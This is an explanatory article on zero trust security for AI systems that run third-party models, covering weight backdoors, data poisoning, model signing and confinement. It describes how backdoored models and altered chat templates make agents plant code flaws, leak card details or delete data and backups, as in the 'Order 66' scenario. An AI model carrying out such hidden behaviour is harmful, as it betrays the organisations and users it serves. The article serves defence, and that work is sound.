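# Zero trust for AI systems built on third-party models and data

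## What zero trust assumes and what a third-party model is

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that trusts no user, device or component by default and checks each request for access. Engineers developed it for company networks, to guard against intruders who had already got past the firewall. Many organisations now build AI systems around a model that somebody else trained, or train their own on data that strangers collected, so the threat may be the model itself. A downloaded model can carry hidden behaviour in its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Specialists disagree about how far zero trust helps here. Some would focus on checking models and data before use, and others on confining the model while it runs. Still others think confinement is not enough and the model itself has to be sound.

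### How zero trust came about

Companies traditionally protected their networks with a perimeter. Firewalls kept the internet out, and machines on the inside could mostly reach one another freely. In early 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue against relying on this. Spencer and Pizio (2023) write in *The de-perimeterisation of information security* that firewalls were getting hard to maintain at the time, as traffic grew in volume and variety, and that the interior of the network was vulnerable. The forum proposed "de-perimeterisation", which a definition quoted in TaoSecurity's *The Jericho Forum* (2005) describes as changing organisation and technology so that companies could work together beyond their existing perimeters. Microsoft, which counts the forum's work among the earliest on zero trust, summarises the shift as "secure assets where they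 are".

The term "zero trust" came six years later. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces it to the research firm Forrester, where John Kindervag was an analyst. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, attacked the old ideal of a network built like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft middle. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords and sold credit reports to a criminal ring. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports until 2002. The ring stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never noticed the theft, which one of their customers discovered. A stronger firewall would not have helped, because the passwords were genuine.

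Kindervag proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted, including traffic from inside the network. He recommended that organisations secure every connection wherever it comes from, inspect and log the traffic, and apply least privilege, giving each user or component only the access it needs for its current task.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then turned the idea into a reference design, Special Publication 800-207. There Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". This is still the standard text, and NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on 19 example systems that follow it. Of its seven tenets, four matter most for AI models:

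- The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
- Policy is dynamic. A decision can depend on the account, the software on the device, the time of day and how the account has behaved before.
- The organisation trusts no asset inherently, even one that it owns. It keeps measuring the condition of its machines and software, and it can refuse connections from a machine with known vulnerabilities.
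- Checks come before access and go on during it, so that a session can lose its permission halfway through.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the personnel database. A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. In NIST's design, the policy decision point has two parts. The policy engine makes the decision based on the account's privileges, the laptop's recorded state, the database's requirements and any current threat reports. The policy administrator carries out the decision. If access is allowed, it sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by issuing a session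 key.

That gateway is the policy enforcement point, the component in the path of the request that carries out the decision. (Strictly, the enforcement point also includes the program on the laptop.) Data flows only once both ends have connected. The channel closes when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails a repeated identity check.

The area behind the gateway is what NIST calls an implicit trust zone, where everything gets the same trust because it has passed the last enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where every passenger goes through a security checkpoint to reach the gates. Beyond the checkpoint, passengers, staff and crew mix in the boarding area, and the airport treats them all as trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what they do there, just as an enforcement point "cannot apply additional policies beyond its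 location in the flow of traffic". NIST therefore advises moving enforcement points closer to the resources and making each trust zone as small as possible. One way to do this is segmentation, which divides a system into parts so that an attacker who compromises one does not get the others.

Some parts of a system are hard to separate from each other. NIST mentions old database systems that have no interface for connecting to their own gateway. An organisation can put a single gateway at the edge of the whole group, but it may then be unable to protect each resource individually.

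Even with smaller zones, zero trust does not take away access that the policy grants on purpose. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has both the login and the laptop of a real personnel employee may still be able to read the personnel database. Zero trust keeps that attacker away from the payroll system and the source code, and it may detect an odd pattern of use.

### What it means to assume compromise

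Rose and colleagues write that assets should "always act as if an attacker is present on the enterprise network". This is a premise for design, much as a building code requires fire doors on every floor without predicting a fire on any of them. An engineer who assumes that a component is compromised asks what it could reach and what would stop it. The engineer need not think that the component is probably hostile, and should still ask these questions after a clean test result. Applying the premise to a downloaded model is not an accusation against anyone, and it gives no information about how many downloaded models contain anything harmful.

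People often shorten the premise to "assume breach", which is broader than NIST's definition. *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a model which assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". NIST's definition avoids estimating whether a breach has occurred, because it only asks that the network be "viewed as" compromised. The slogan also covers more than the network. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) says that any traffic, user, device or infrastructure "may be compromised", although it credits the principle to NIST's document.

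This difference matters for AI models. If the design distrusts only the network, a model that runs on the organisation's own server under a proper account looks like something to protect, whereas a design that distrusts everything also distrusts the model. NIST's tenet about assets narrows the gap, but it relies on signs such as patch levels, known vulnerabilities and unapproved software. A server running a backdoored model could be fully patched and contain nothing the organisation hadn't approved.

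In the classical guidance, the closest example to a bad model is NSA's 2021 account of a compromised supplier. An attacker hides malicious code in a popular network device or application, and the customer installs and updates the product as good practice recommends. On a traditional network, the product would be inside and fully trusted. Under zero trust, it has few privileges, other segments are closed to it, and the network refuses connections by default, so an attempt to contact the attacker's server would probably fail. These external protections limit where the product can connect and what data it can get, but they do little about a product built or altered to do its permitted job badly.

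### What is in a downloaded model

To run a language model, software turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers in the tables are the model's weights, also called parameters. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the cyber security agencies of eight countries issued together, defines a model as the structure that transforms inputs into outputs "based on patterns learned from training data".

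Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read, but a model's weights are learned rather than written. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a malicious change to code, whereas behaviour that a model has learned from tampered data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights using a huge amount of text, much of it public web pages and code, until the model predicts text well. In fine-tuning, the same developer or someone else trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example conversations or answers that people have rated.

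Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when software adds it to the model. The most common type, LoRA, stores two thin tables whose product is the change to a large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million, an adapter of "rank" 16 needs only about 131,000. Adapters are therefore cheap to make and easy to share.

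A user downloads a model artifact, which consists of the weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, the templates that format conversations, the configuration files and any code. Several people or companies may have contributed to it. For example, one company may pretrain the model and another fine-tune it, and a volunteer may then quantize it (store the weights with less precision so that they fit on smaller hardware) or merge it with another model. The record of these steps is the model's provenance, and it is often the only thing that connects the file on the user's disk to the developer whose name is on it.

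*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) finds that an attacker could compromise a model at almost every step in this chain. The original developer has the most power to do so because it controls the training, but a hostile author of an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy could also plant a backdoor. Matsuoka adds that a model's country of origin is not evidence of a backdoor.

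### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can change a model's weights through the training data or directly. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. The agencies' guidance defines model poisoning as a malicious change to the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI, also lists the two separately.

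An attacker can poison a model even when its developer is honest. The attacker plants text where the developer will collect it, and ordinary training can then write the attacker's intended behaviour into the weights. Poisoning pretraining data requires no access to the developer's systems, because much of the data is public. But Banerjee and Aarne note that the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or, if it does, whether it has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters first.

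An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained model, or train a bad version separately and swap it in. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about swaps than crude edits, because zeroed weights are easy to see and random noise causes a sudden drop in accuracy compared with the developer's saved copies. This ranking makes sense for a large laboratory that keeps a log of its own training, but someone who downloads the model has no such log and may have nothing to compare the file with.

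The distinction determines which checks can work. A digital signature or a checksum (a short number computed from the file) can expose a swapped file, because that file differs from the one the developer released. A model that learned from poisoned data passes these checks, because it is exactly the file the developer released.

### Backdoors as conditional policies

The attack that tests zero trust hardest is the weight backdoor: hidden behaviour, stored in a model's weights, that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is the trigger. Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. With a single letter *s* for the whole situation the system is in, the formula is:

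$$
P_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}
$$

The left side is the probability that the system produces the output or action *a*. The weights are θ. The situation *s* includes everything else that affects the result: the user's input, the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory, and the software that runs the model. *T* is a yes-or-no test on all of these. The system follows the malicious policy when *T* = 1 and the normal policy when *T* = 0. The attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably, the normal policy to perform as well as a clean model, and *T* almost never to equal 1 by accident.

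One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a coding model that recognises from context that it is working on US government software, and then adds subtle vulnerabilities. If a bank tests this model on 10,000 of its own files, the trigger is always absent (T = 0) and every answer is normal. If testers who know the trigger try the model on 200 government files and find the planted flaw in 180 of the results, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears, is 90%. The bank's test, though large and careful, could not measure this rate because it never included the trigger.

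A trigger can be a rare phrase. Matsuoka also lists dates, combinations of ordinary words, the content of a web page, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these exist only when the model is part of a larger system, so testing the model alone in a chat window cannot show that it is safe when connected to an inbox and a database.

The formula is deliberately general, and an attacker could produce the same two branches without changing θ by planting an instruction in the system's memory or in a plug-in. Matsuoka uses "model-weight backdoor" only when the condition is in the weights. Ordinary malware in a model artifact's code is a separate problem, as is a hosted service that quietly keeps its customers' prompts. All of these can cause the same loss of data, but they need different remedies, since deleting a bad plug-in does not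 fix bad weights.

### Where a checkpoint can stand

A model's weights do nothing on their own. Matsuoka observes that a model on a local machine with no network connection cannot "phone home", whatever its weights encode. A model can do harm beyond its own text only if somebody acts on its output or it has tools. A model connected to tools that let it act is called an agent. The agent outputs a request, such as "read this file" or "send this message", and ordinary software carries it out.

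That is a natural place for an enforcement point. The model is the subject, the file is the resource, and the policy can let the agent read support tickets while blocking every message to an outside address. Designs that confine a model build on this boundary, which does not depend on the model being trustworthy.

It does have the weakness of the stolen laptop. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing zero trust systems check who is requesting access and in what context. It calls this "necessary but insufficient" for AI agents, because an agent with valid credentials can still depart from its task. The paper is discussing agents that an attacker has hijacked through hostile input. A backdoored agent can also depart from its task with valid credentials, but the hostile part came with the model. For example, the coding model uses its permission to write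 code when it writes its flawed function.

Zero trust divides a network into segments and checks requests between them. It is hard to do the same inside a model because it is unclear what a checkpoint there would check. Engineers can halt the computation between two layers and read the numbers there, and some methods of looking for backdoors do so. But those numbers include no sender, named resource or request, so a policy decision point has nothing to evaluate. The artifact also has no labels showing which weights are used to write good code and which are used to detect the trigger, and the same weights may do both.

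So the model resembles NIST's old database system, with one gateway at the edge and no way to protect the parts individually. It is a single implicit trust zone. An organisation can remove all tools, credentials and other software from the zone, but the whole model will still be in it.

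## The view that models and data should be verified before use

An organisation that cannot divide a model into smaller trust zones can still control which models it uses. A downloaded model is a fixed set of files until it is run, so security staff can compare the files with the developer's originals, scan and test them, and reject them if they find a problem. Once the model is in service, it is harder to remove because other systems depend on it, and it may already have done harm.

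The NCSC-NZ guidance recommends validating models "at the point of retrieval" and treating all web content as untrusted. For data, it says prevention often works better than detection. It also recommends that organisations keep monitoring a model after admitting it, so it does not present the initial check as a complete defence.

The case for verification is strongest for easy attacks. Uploading a doctored copy of a popular model under a similar name, or swapping a file on a download server, takes no skill in machine learning. Checking the file's origin can stop both attacks, and it takes little effort compared with studying the model's behaviour. It also fits zero trust, because it replaces an assumption with evidence. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing as a "shift from implicit to explicit trust".

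### Signing a model and checking the signature

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats a model's files as one unit. It works like this:

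1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. This is a checksum that changes if even one bit of the file does, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
2. The software writes a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
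4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

Publishers can sign with a key they already have, but keeping a private key safe for years is hard. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign with a login instead. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore's parts: an ordinary login system identifies the signer, a certificate links that identity to the signature, and a public log records both. The log, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) identifies as Rekor, also lets a company look for signatures in its name that it did not make.

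The user has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* requires users checking a Granite model to enter a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. A check that accepted any valid signature would not stop an attacker from signing a doctored model with their own account and passing it off as genuine.

If an organisation checks a model only at download, somebody could alter the stored file afterwards. Checking again whenever a server loads the model can remove most of that risk. On Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, a component called the storage initializer fetches the model before the server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) calls this component the accepted enforcement point for downloaded models. The initializer can act as a policy enforcement point, as NIST uses the term, by refusing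 to pass on a model that fails the check.

The policy can require more than a valid signature. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to repeat the process for every new version. Suppose a bank approves version 2.1 of a model and records its hash. If the developer releases version 2.2 the next day with a valid signature, the bank's servers will not load it until staff have tested it. The registry also blocks old versions that the bank has withdrawn but whose signatures are still valid.

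### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who controlled the named key or account signed the list of files, and that no file on the list has changed since. Sigstore also keeps a public record of the signing.

A signature does not prove that the signer trained the model, looked at the training data or tested anything. A thief with the publisher's login can produce a valid signature, much as Cummings's passwords were genuine. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif adds that Sigstore's signatures on model files cover neither the origin of the training data nor the answers the model later gives.

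The developer's signature also doesn't cover changes that other people make to the file. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign that copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored copy just as validly. The volunteer's signature identifies who published the copy, but the user still cannot tell whether it is a faithful conversion of the developer's model.

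### Safe formats and the chat-template attack

Some model files can run code. Python's traditional "pickle" format, for example, stores instructions for reconstructing an object, and an attacker can add instructions that install malware when a user loads the model. Researchers have repeatedly found such files on public hubs. NCSC-NZ recommends using formats that store only weights or a fixed graph of calculations, and turning on the weights-only option in the software that loads models. The agencies see few significant downsides. This probably offers the best trade-off of the entry checks, because it removes a whole class of attack without requiring the user to trust anyone.

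A file can contain no malicious code in the usual sense and still change what the model does. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the format the model was trained on, marking which words came from the user and which from the system. It runs on every request, before the model processes anything. In GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

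Without changing the weights, the researchers altered templates so that a chosen, ordinary-sounding phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction. They then tested 18 models from seven families with the clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions.

With the clean template and no trigger phrase, the models answered 90% of questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the phrase, they answered 15% correctly. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become, a model with the altered template said a doctor instead of a priest. In another test, the hidden instruction made models include an attacker's web address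 in their answers, but only when the trigger and the altered template were both present. They included the address 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on agents. A shopping agent with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs without the trigger. These samples are small, but the team also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard sets of agent tasks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered episodes for two models and in 19% for a third. The third model rarely refused. When the attack failed, it was mostly because the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning. A defence that marks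 outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction arrived as part of the system's own message.

When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, the site's security scans raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, but the models' templates contained only ordinary formatting logic. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running local models, had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote up their findings.

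All of these models would pass a check of the weights alone, because their weights were unchanged. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which tested a related attack, likewise found that signing only some of the files is not enough. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack by construction, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

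Even a signature on the whole bundle helps only if the right person made it. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, the attacker is a redistributor, who could truthfully sign the altered file as their own work. The team suggests comparing a downloaded template with the one the original developer published. This would catch the added lines, but it would also flag templates that many organisations customise for good reasons. Hubs might be better placed to check. In April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a hub to review them all and then check only new ones.

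### Outside data and bills of materials

NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations quarantine outside datasets on a dedicated, isolated system, run automated scans for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move the data to internal systems only after it meets a basic standard. Staff then check that the data is what they expected, and they can filter out unusual records. Isolation protects well against malware in a dataset but less well against careful poisoning, where each record may look normal and the scanner has no known pattern to search for.

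Lineage tracking would address the same problem by giving the user a history of every change to the dataset since its creation, instead of a single hash of the finished version. The user could then see who added the suspicious records and when. The agencies describe these methods as still in development. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), developers also have no efficient way to tie records about training data cryptographically to the resulting model, so a user could verify a clean dataset's whole history and still be unable to prove that the developer trained the model on it.

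An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) sets out the minimum contents of this list. For each model, they include the producer, a hash, the training methods and any earlier model it was built on. For each dataset, they include a hash, the sources, the collection method and any later processing and labelling. The elements are voluntary, and the group writes that a list is not sufficient on its own. It has to feed into tools that use the information, such as software that compares components with published vulnerabilities.

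A bill of materials is also only a statement by whoever wrote it. Sharif notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. The G7 list does include the author's signature, which identifies who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is accurate.

### Rebuilding a model from its parts

A more demanding check is the reproducible build, which avoids relying on the supplier's finished file. The developer publishes the components and instructions, and the user builds the product and compares its hash with the developer's. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai report that in continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, over 96% of packages for one common type of processor come out identical when rebuilt.

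To check a large language model by repeating its training, the user would need the complete training data, which most developers do not release, and enough computing power. Few organisations that chose an existing model to avoid training one could afford that computing power. Rounding can also prevent the final weights from matching. Different processors and programs round the results of calculations at different points, and these tiny differences can grow over the huge number of training steps because each step starts from the results of the one before.

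Liu and Tsai show how much trouble rounding causes even in quantization, which is far simpler than training. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the file for someone else to rebuild it exactly, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

The researchers then tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four of these repositories. They matched one using only what the publisher had disclosed. After supplying two missing details, they matched seven on one type of processor. One detail was the precision the publisher had used for each table of weights. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The eighth file came from an older release of the software,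 and they never found the settings that reproduced it.

An attempt to recalculate one publisher's calibration statistics from the same text did not exactly reproduce any of the 186 sets of values. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but these differences changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized model.

The results are encouraging for quantized copies, because publishers could record the missing details with almost no effort. Users could then confirm that a volunteer's copy came from the developer's weights. But a perfect rebuild also reproduces any flaws in the original weights or training data. If the original weights contain a backdoor, conversion without tampering will usually preserve it, and retraining on the same poisoned data would probably reintroduce it.

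### How widely organisations use these checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although it still describes signing as experimental in its documentation. By contrast, Fogel and colleagues describe volunteers' copies in the GGUF format as circulating without signatures or any record of who has handled them.

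Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found in July 2026 that producers had begun to sign, but verification on the download path was still manual. Requirements and dedicated tools might help. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and registries for ordinary software, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality.

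Model publishers often put little of the information needed for a bill of materials online. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate these lists from publishers' online information for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none reached 70. Only 39% included any information about datasets, and 10% had a safety assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there.

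The tool may have caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use on any of nearly 98,000 model pages, which is hard to believe. The study also doesn't show how many publishers issue a bill of materials themselves, because the researchers generated all the lists. Still, a buyer who wants to know what data went into a model will often find nothing to check.

### A model poisoned before signing

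The main objection to this view is that poisoned data or an insider's backdoor can compromise a model before anyone signs it, and the model will then pass every integrity check. Something similar happened with ordinary software in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. Intruders got into the company's build process, and customers installed a malicious update that carried the company's valid signature.

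NCSC-NZ acknowledges in its guidance that hashes and signatures verify a dataset only against its source and miss any changes "made to the data prior to publishing". It recommends the same methods for models and refers back to that passage, so the limit applies there too. Testing before use will not reveal a backdoor either, unless the tests happen to include its trigger.

Defenders of signing reply that it narrows the list of people who could have tampered with the model. Without a signature, anyone who handled the file between the developer and the user could have done it, including the hub and every volunteer who copied it. With a signature, the tampering must have happened before the signing, unless the attacker stole the means to sign. Signing therefore helps a lot against swapped files but less against data poisoning, because a developer who trains on the public web has taken in text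 from millions of strangers.

Supporters of verification also argue that signing makes publishers accountable. In a case study by OpenSSF, a model hub controls who may sign on behalf of each organisation, and a public log records every signing. A company therefore cannot later deny releasing a file, and it has a reputation and contracts to lose. The argument is weaker for a volunteer who signs with a throwaway account and can open another.

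The most practical argument for verification is that it makes compromised models easier to recall. Google (2025) expects that signed, machine-readable records could automate much of the work of responding to a compromise. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in a popular model. An organisation with a registry can look up the hash, find every server that runs the model and block it the same day, without first having to work out which models are in a folder of renamed downloads.

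Recalling a bad model is harder when others have fine-tuned or merged it, because each new version has a different hash. *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out three levels of signing. The basic level protects individual files. The next links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, so that a recall can trace the versions derived from a bad model. At the top level, software can automatically check signed statements about a model against an organisation's policies. A recall starts only after somebody has found the backdoor, and until then the registry will continue to list the model as approved.

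## The view that an untrusted model can be used behind strict limits

An organisation can prepare for an undiscovered backdoor by limiting what the model can do. The software that carries out the model's requests can refuse to delete a database, whether the request results from a backdoor, a hostile email or a mistake. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what triggers the backdoor, or even whether one exists.

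Matsuoka's argument focuses on the harness, the software that prepares a model's input, holds its credentials and runs its tools. A backdoor that fails harmlessly in a read-only test environment could destroy a company's data if the harness gave the model a command line, cloud credentials and writable shared storage. A clean model with too many permissions can also do a lot of damage.

Some practitioners already work this way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and found four ways their organisations establish trust in AI. One of them, containment-based trust, "treats the AI model itself as fundamentally untrusted" and relies on the architecture around it. The clearest example came from the head of a national government's digital platform, whose team's first rule is "zero trust LLM". The model never receives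 raw personal data, because other software masks it first. About 94% of the development staff there use generative AI daily, although the organisation is still writing its policies. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues think containment makes such heavy use tolerable.

The interviews show that experienced engineers hold this view and build systems around it, but the study didn't test how well any of those systems work. The interviewees talked mostly about unreliable output, which is a different problem from a planted backdoor, although the same limits can help with both.

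### The main limits

The most detailed official version of this approach is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it issued in May 2026 with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends checking an agent's identity and permissions for each request at a central policy decision point.

One of its scenarios shows why a single check at start-up is not enough. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access, without reviewing what the component needs. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions cached at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and weak segmentation lets them reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request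 would stop the agent from relying on stale permissions, and better segmentation would keep the attacker from reaching the other agents.

The check has to run outside the model. Suppose a company writes "never refund more than £50" in the model's instructions. A clean model will usually comply, but a backdoored one may ignore the rule when its trigger appears. Matsuoka likewise does not count a permission list as an enforced limit if the model itself interprets the list.

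Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password or key. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and separate credentials for high-impact actions, issued only when needed. It is even safer for the harness to add the credential after the model writes its request, so the model never sees it.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system controls the files, programs and network connections that a process can use. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for code that AI agents run on Linux. The sandbox can hold a program's file changes separately until the program finishes, so the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Limits like these help only if somebody turns them on, and Matsuoka points out that OpenClaw, an agent harness, comes with its sandbox off by default.

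Outbound network limits target data theft. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a successful leak: the model can access a secret, the trigger is active, the model has the authority to act, there is a permitted route out, and the attacker can receive and decode the result. Removing any one condition stops the leak. The permitted route is often the easiest to remove, because many agents need to contact only a few addresses.

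A list of permitted addresses can still be too coarse, since one address may serve both a legitimate service and an endpoint that the attacker controls. Sandlock can therefore check the type, host name and path of a web request. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program inside the sandbox accepts Sandlock's own security certificate. A task can also be split into stages, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access and a stage with network access receives only what the first explicitly passes on.

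Protected backups limit destruction, but they need separate credentials because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can prevent recovery. Matsuoka adds that a restored system may contain the same hidden instructions, for example in the agent's stored memory, so staff have to rebuild that memory from records they trust. The agencies apply similar reasoning to logs, recommending that agents have no write access and that a person review any deletion request.

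### A support agent with a backdoored model

Suppose an online shop runs its support agent on a model with a backdoor in its weights, triggered by an ordinary-sounding phrase. An attacker who knows the phrase opens a customer account, buys a £40 kettle that works perfectly, and sends in a complaint about it that contains the phrase.

When the ticket arrives, the shop's ticket software gives the agent a credential that is valid for ten minutes and covers only this customer and this order. The agent has three tools, which read a customer's record, reply to the customer and refund an order of up to £50. The trigger activates the backdoor, and the model outputs three malicious requests.

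The model first requests another customer's record. The gateway in front of the customer database passes the request to the policy decision point, which compares the customer number in the request with the one in the credential. They don't match, so the gateway refuses the request. The model's output might include a claim that both accounts belong to the same person, but the policy doesn't treat that output as evidence.

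The model then tries to send the shop's internal notes on the ticket to an outside email address. The reply tool has no address field because the ticket software fills in the customer's address. The model next tries to open a direct web connection, which the sandbox blocks.

Finally, the model requests a £40 refund. The policy decision point confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that the customer paid £40, that nobody has already refunded it and that the amount is under £50, so the refund goes through. The only thing wrong with the refund is that the kettle works, and the shop's systems have no record of that. If the shop wants an agent that can refund broken kettles, it has to authorise a person or a system to accept a complaint as true.

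The shop can still limit its total loss by setting a daily limit on refunds. Without one, the shop loses £8,000 if accomplices send 200 such complaints in a day. With a limit of £500, the agent can issue only 12 refunds of £40 before a person has to take over. The policy decision point has to keep a running total to enforce the limit, because each refund looks fine on its own. The limit delays honest customers on a busy day.

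This design also lets the model leak the internal notes by copying them into its reply to the customer, who is the attacker, even though it cannot send them to an outside address. To stop that, the shop has to control where information goes as well as which tools the model uses.

### Matsuoka's defensive cut sets

The support agent could lose the shop some money. Matsuoka analyses a much larger disaster, which he calls "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army on the people it served. In this scenario, many of a company's agents carry the same hidden rule, perhaps from a popular adapter or a shared memory record. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates the rule, and the agents delete everything they can reach, including the backups.

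Six conditions have to hold together, which Matsuoka writes as:

$$
C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The letters stand for the following:

- *I*: a hidden malicious rule is present.
- *D*: it survives until the attacker needs it.
- *T*: something activates it.
- *A*: the harness gives the agent effective authority to act.
- *W*: an important target is within that authority.
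- *U*: detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack also has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka considers three routes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{pre}} &= C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{seed}} &= C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{worm}} &= C \wedge R_P
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first route, a shared model or add-on spreads the hidden rule ($R_I$), and a message sent to many agents triggers it ($R_T$). In the second, the agents start clean and pick up the rule later from shared memory or configuration ($R_S$), and a similar message then triggers it. In the third, the agents pass the attack to one another ($R_P$).

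A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks all three routes. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route. Matsuoka's minimal cut sets are each of the six core conditions alone, the pair {$R_T$, $R_P$} and the triple {$R_I$, $R_S$, $R_P$}. So a company that only scans its downloads has not blocked the attack, because clean agents can still pick up the rule later. Filtering out trigger messages is also not enough if agents can infect each other.

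The cut sets are equally good in theory, but some are harder to achieve in practice. To remove *I*, *D* or *T*, the defender has to find a hidden rule or anticipate its trigger. Ordinary software can enforce limits on *A* and *W*, and separate offline backups can limit *U*. A single authorisation gate outside the model cuts *A* on all three routes. This is probably the best formal argument for confinement, because the gate requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

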